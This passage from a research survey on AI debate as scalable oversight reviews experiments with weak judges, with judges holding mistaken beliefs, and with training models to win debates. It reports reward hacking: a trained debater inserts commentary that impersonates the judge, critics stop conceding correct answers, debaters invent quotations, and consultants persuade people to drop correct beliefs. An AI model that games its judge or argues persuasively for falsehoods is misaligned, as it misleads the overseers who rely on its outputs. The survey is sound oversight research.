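Suppose skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and the target is 400 points above the first overseer. If models of equal general ability are evenly matched, direct oversight succeeds 9.1% of the time, and adding one model halfway between the two lowers this to 5.8%. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game at equal ability, direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time, and the extra model raises this to 58%. In this example, the chain helps only when the overseer has an advantage at equal ability. The formula also treats the steps as independent,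 and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real errors could compound across steps.

### Judges who can see everything

The experiments without hidden texts had mixed results, so it was still unclear when debate helps a judge check an answer it can see in full. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A proposer solved the problem, a critic from the same model said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison without a critic, the proposer defended its own answer, so unlike a consultant in the earlier studies, it never had to argue for something it thought was wrong.

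Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which rates a judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last column gives the change from adding a critic, in percentage points:

| Task | Debaters (solve alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 (p < 0.001) |
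| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 (p = 0.23) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (p = 0.93) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 (p < 0.01) |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 (p < 0.01) |

The wording of the instructions mattered too. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

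Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about as many correct ones as before. A critic might point out an input on which the program fails, and the judge can then check it. In the two pairs with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also did less checking of its own after the critic's argument, and tended to report the disagreement as what each side had claimed.

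The experiment tests two assumptions of the theorems, that the honest debater can find a flaw and that the judge can check the disputed step. Both assumptions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Their blog post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) adds results on mathematics and describes the condition instead as a minimum level of capability in the judge. That level can't simply be the ability to do the task, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight and still benefited from debate.

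Rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference. In the theory, each extra round lets debate settle harder questions, and the result for PSPACE requires many rounds. These experiments support only the first exchange, in which one model proposes an answer and another points out a flaw.

### Judges with mistaken beliefs

Human judges usually know something about the subject already, and some of what they believe is false. A belief that everybody shares cannot count as an error in the oracle model, but it can in experiments with known answers. Two studies have measured whether debate corrects such false beliefs.

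*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports on 448 debates and 448 consultancies in which people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Among people who began with mainstream views, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, apparently because consultants arguing for false claims persuaded some of them to abandon correct beliefs.

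Participants in that study judged several debates each, so one debate could have influenced their view of the next. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave each person a single debate. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The judges simply knew less than the debaters, and the researchers hid nothing from them. The study had 507 human participants across five experiments.

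Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates, of whom 38 were right at first and 53 at the end. This is fairly good evidence that debate changed people's minds for the better, but weaker evidence of how reliable they became, since the 95% interval around the final figure runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes guessing. The final accuracies after debate and after consultancy differ by nine points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve.

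Carro and colleagues then combined the judges' answers into group votes. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence gave 65.3% accuracy after debate, up from 45.8% before (p = 0.028). Letting people discuss the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

The results for model judges varied more than the paper's title suggests. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044) but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5% (p < 0.01). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance (p = 0.068). When Carro and colleagues instructed models to start from a true or false general belief, so that about half their first answers were wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but three other leading models did not change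 significantly. Models without this instruction are also not directly comparable with people, because they had probably learned many of the facts in training, so a debate gave them less new information.

When most judges on a panel of models share an error, discussion can draw a correct judge away from the right answer. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it during discussion 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 17.7% of the time. Seven copies did no better than three. When the panel contained different models with different assigned personas, the pattern reversed, and discussion among seven judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). The design does not separate the effect of using different models from that of the personas.

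Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no experts checked their statements and that the questions required knowledge rather than long chains of reasoning. They also assigned the debaters their statements. A model free to choose its own could look for the false claims that people are most likely to accept, and average accuracy over 100 prepared pairs is not evidence of accuracy on those claims.

### Training models to win debates

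Nobody had trained the models in these recent studies to win debates. Training is a harder test, because over many thousands of attempts a model can learn what misleads a particular judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The trained model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the share against. The correct answers were used only to measure the results, not to train the model.

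When Alice trained alone against the judge, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of her solutions contained it by 30% of the way through training. The judge's own reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, Alice did not learn these tricks, and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

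| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone with the judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob with the judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. The gain is only 2.1 percentage points, though Kenton, Janzer and colleagues put the probability that it is real at 99.87%. They consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse after its peak. On tasks without known answers, nobody can see when accuracy peaks and training should stop.

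This result depended on restricting Bob. In early runs without a length limit, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues then capped critiques at 50 to 150 words, which also prevents Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. They think training with debate will probably lead the players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. The debaters in the theorems need no such restrictions, because the judge follows a rule under which the honest side can always win.

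Bob didn't become honest either. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded because he was rewarded only for votes against Alice. In a separate test with access to the correct answers, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. When his reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. The difficulty seems to lie more with the judge, which was noisy and hard to persuade, than with Bob's ability to find errors.

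Extra rounds did help a sufficiently weak judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its replies to under fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Accuracy then held up best when Alice could answer Bob's critique. With the ordinary judge, her reply made no difference, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. This is some evidence for the theory's use of repeated exchanges, but the arguments were often poor, with Bob inventing quotations and Alice replying with capital letters and accusations.

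Researchers disagree about whether Bob needs training. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate. Selecting stronger critiques had no measurable further effect, though the margins of error were too wide to rule out a small benefit. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found in preliminary runs that an untrained critic was no better than none, and concluded that Alice and Bob must learn together. The two findings may be compatible, because picking the best of ten or twenty solutions puts mild pressure on Alice, while long training gives her time to learn to get past a critic who never changes. Arcadia Alignment offers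 a similar explanation for its result.

### Protocols with a proved guarantee

None of these experiments used a protocol with a theorem about debaters of limited computing power. Li and colleagues describe the 2023 and 2024 studies by Michael, Khan, Kenton and their teams as "inspired by" the theoretical protocols. The debates had two sides and a judge, but nobody split a claim into subclaims that together must establish it, questioned isolated copies of a debater, or calculated how sensitive the conclusion was to errors.

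Guan and Hou made the only known attempt to run such a protocol with language models. They trained small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, on prover-estimator debate, using the same kind of story questions as Michael and colleagues. Larger models stood in for the person who judges the last subclaim. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and training barely changed the smallest prover. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the story.

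Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not carry over to this kind of training, and they argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but their evidence is too weak to support these claims. The theorem assumes a prover who can split claims into stable sets of subclaims, and these models couldn't do so coherently. The experiment also departed from the protocol by training the estimator on the correct verdicts instead of the game's payoffs, and the debates were too short to contain a well-hidden flaw. The paper lists the wrong co-authors for Michael and colleagues' study, which is a reason for some caution about its other details.

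As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have run the other two protocols with language models. In the 2020 debates between people, debaters could question a copy of their opponent, but this was one of several rules in an informal game. Holland and colleagues analyse doubly-efficient debate with cross-examination mathematically. Li and colleagues published their sampling protocol only in October, and Arcadia Alignment's next steps include protocols that split problems recursively. The sampling protocol may be the easiest to try, because Bob only has to calculate weights and pick a subclaim at random, which requires no training. An experimenter would still need questions that Alice can split into stable arguments, and enough debates to observe failures that might occur only once in several hundred runs.
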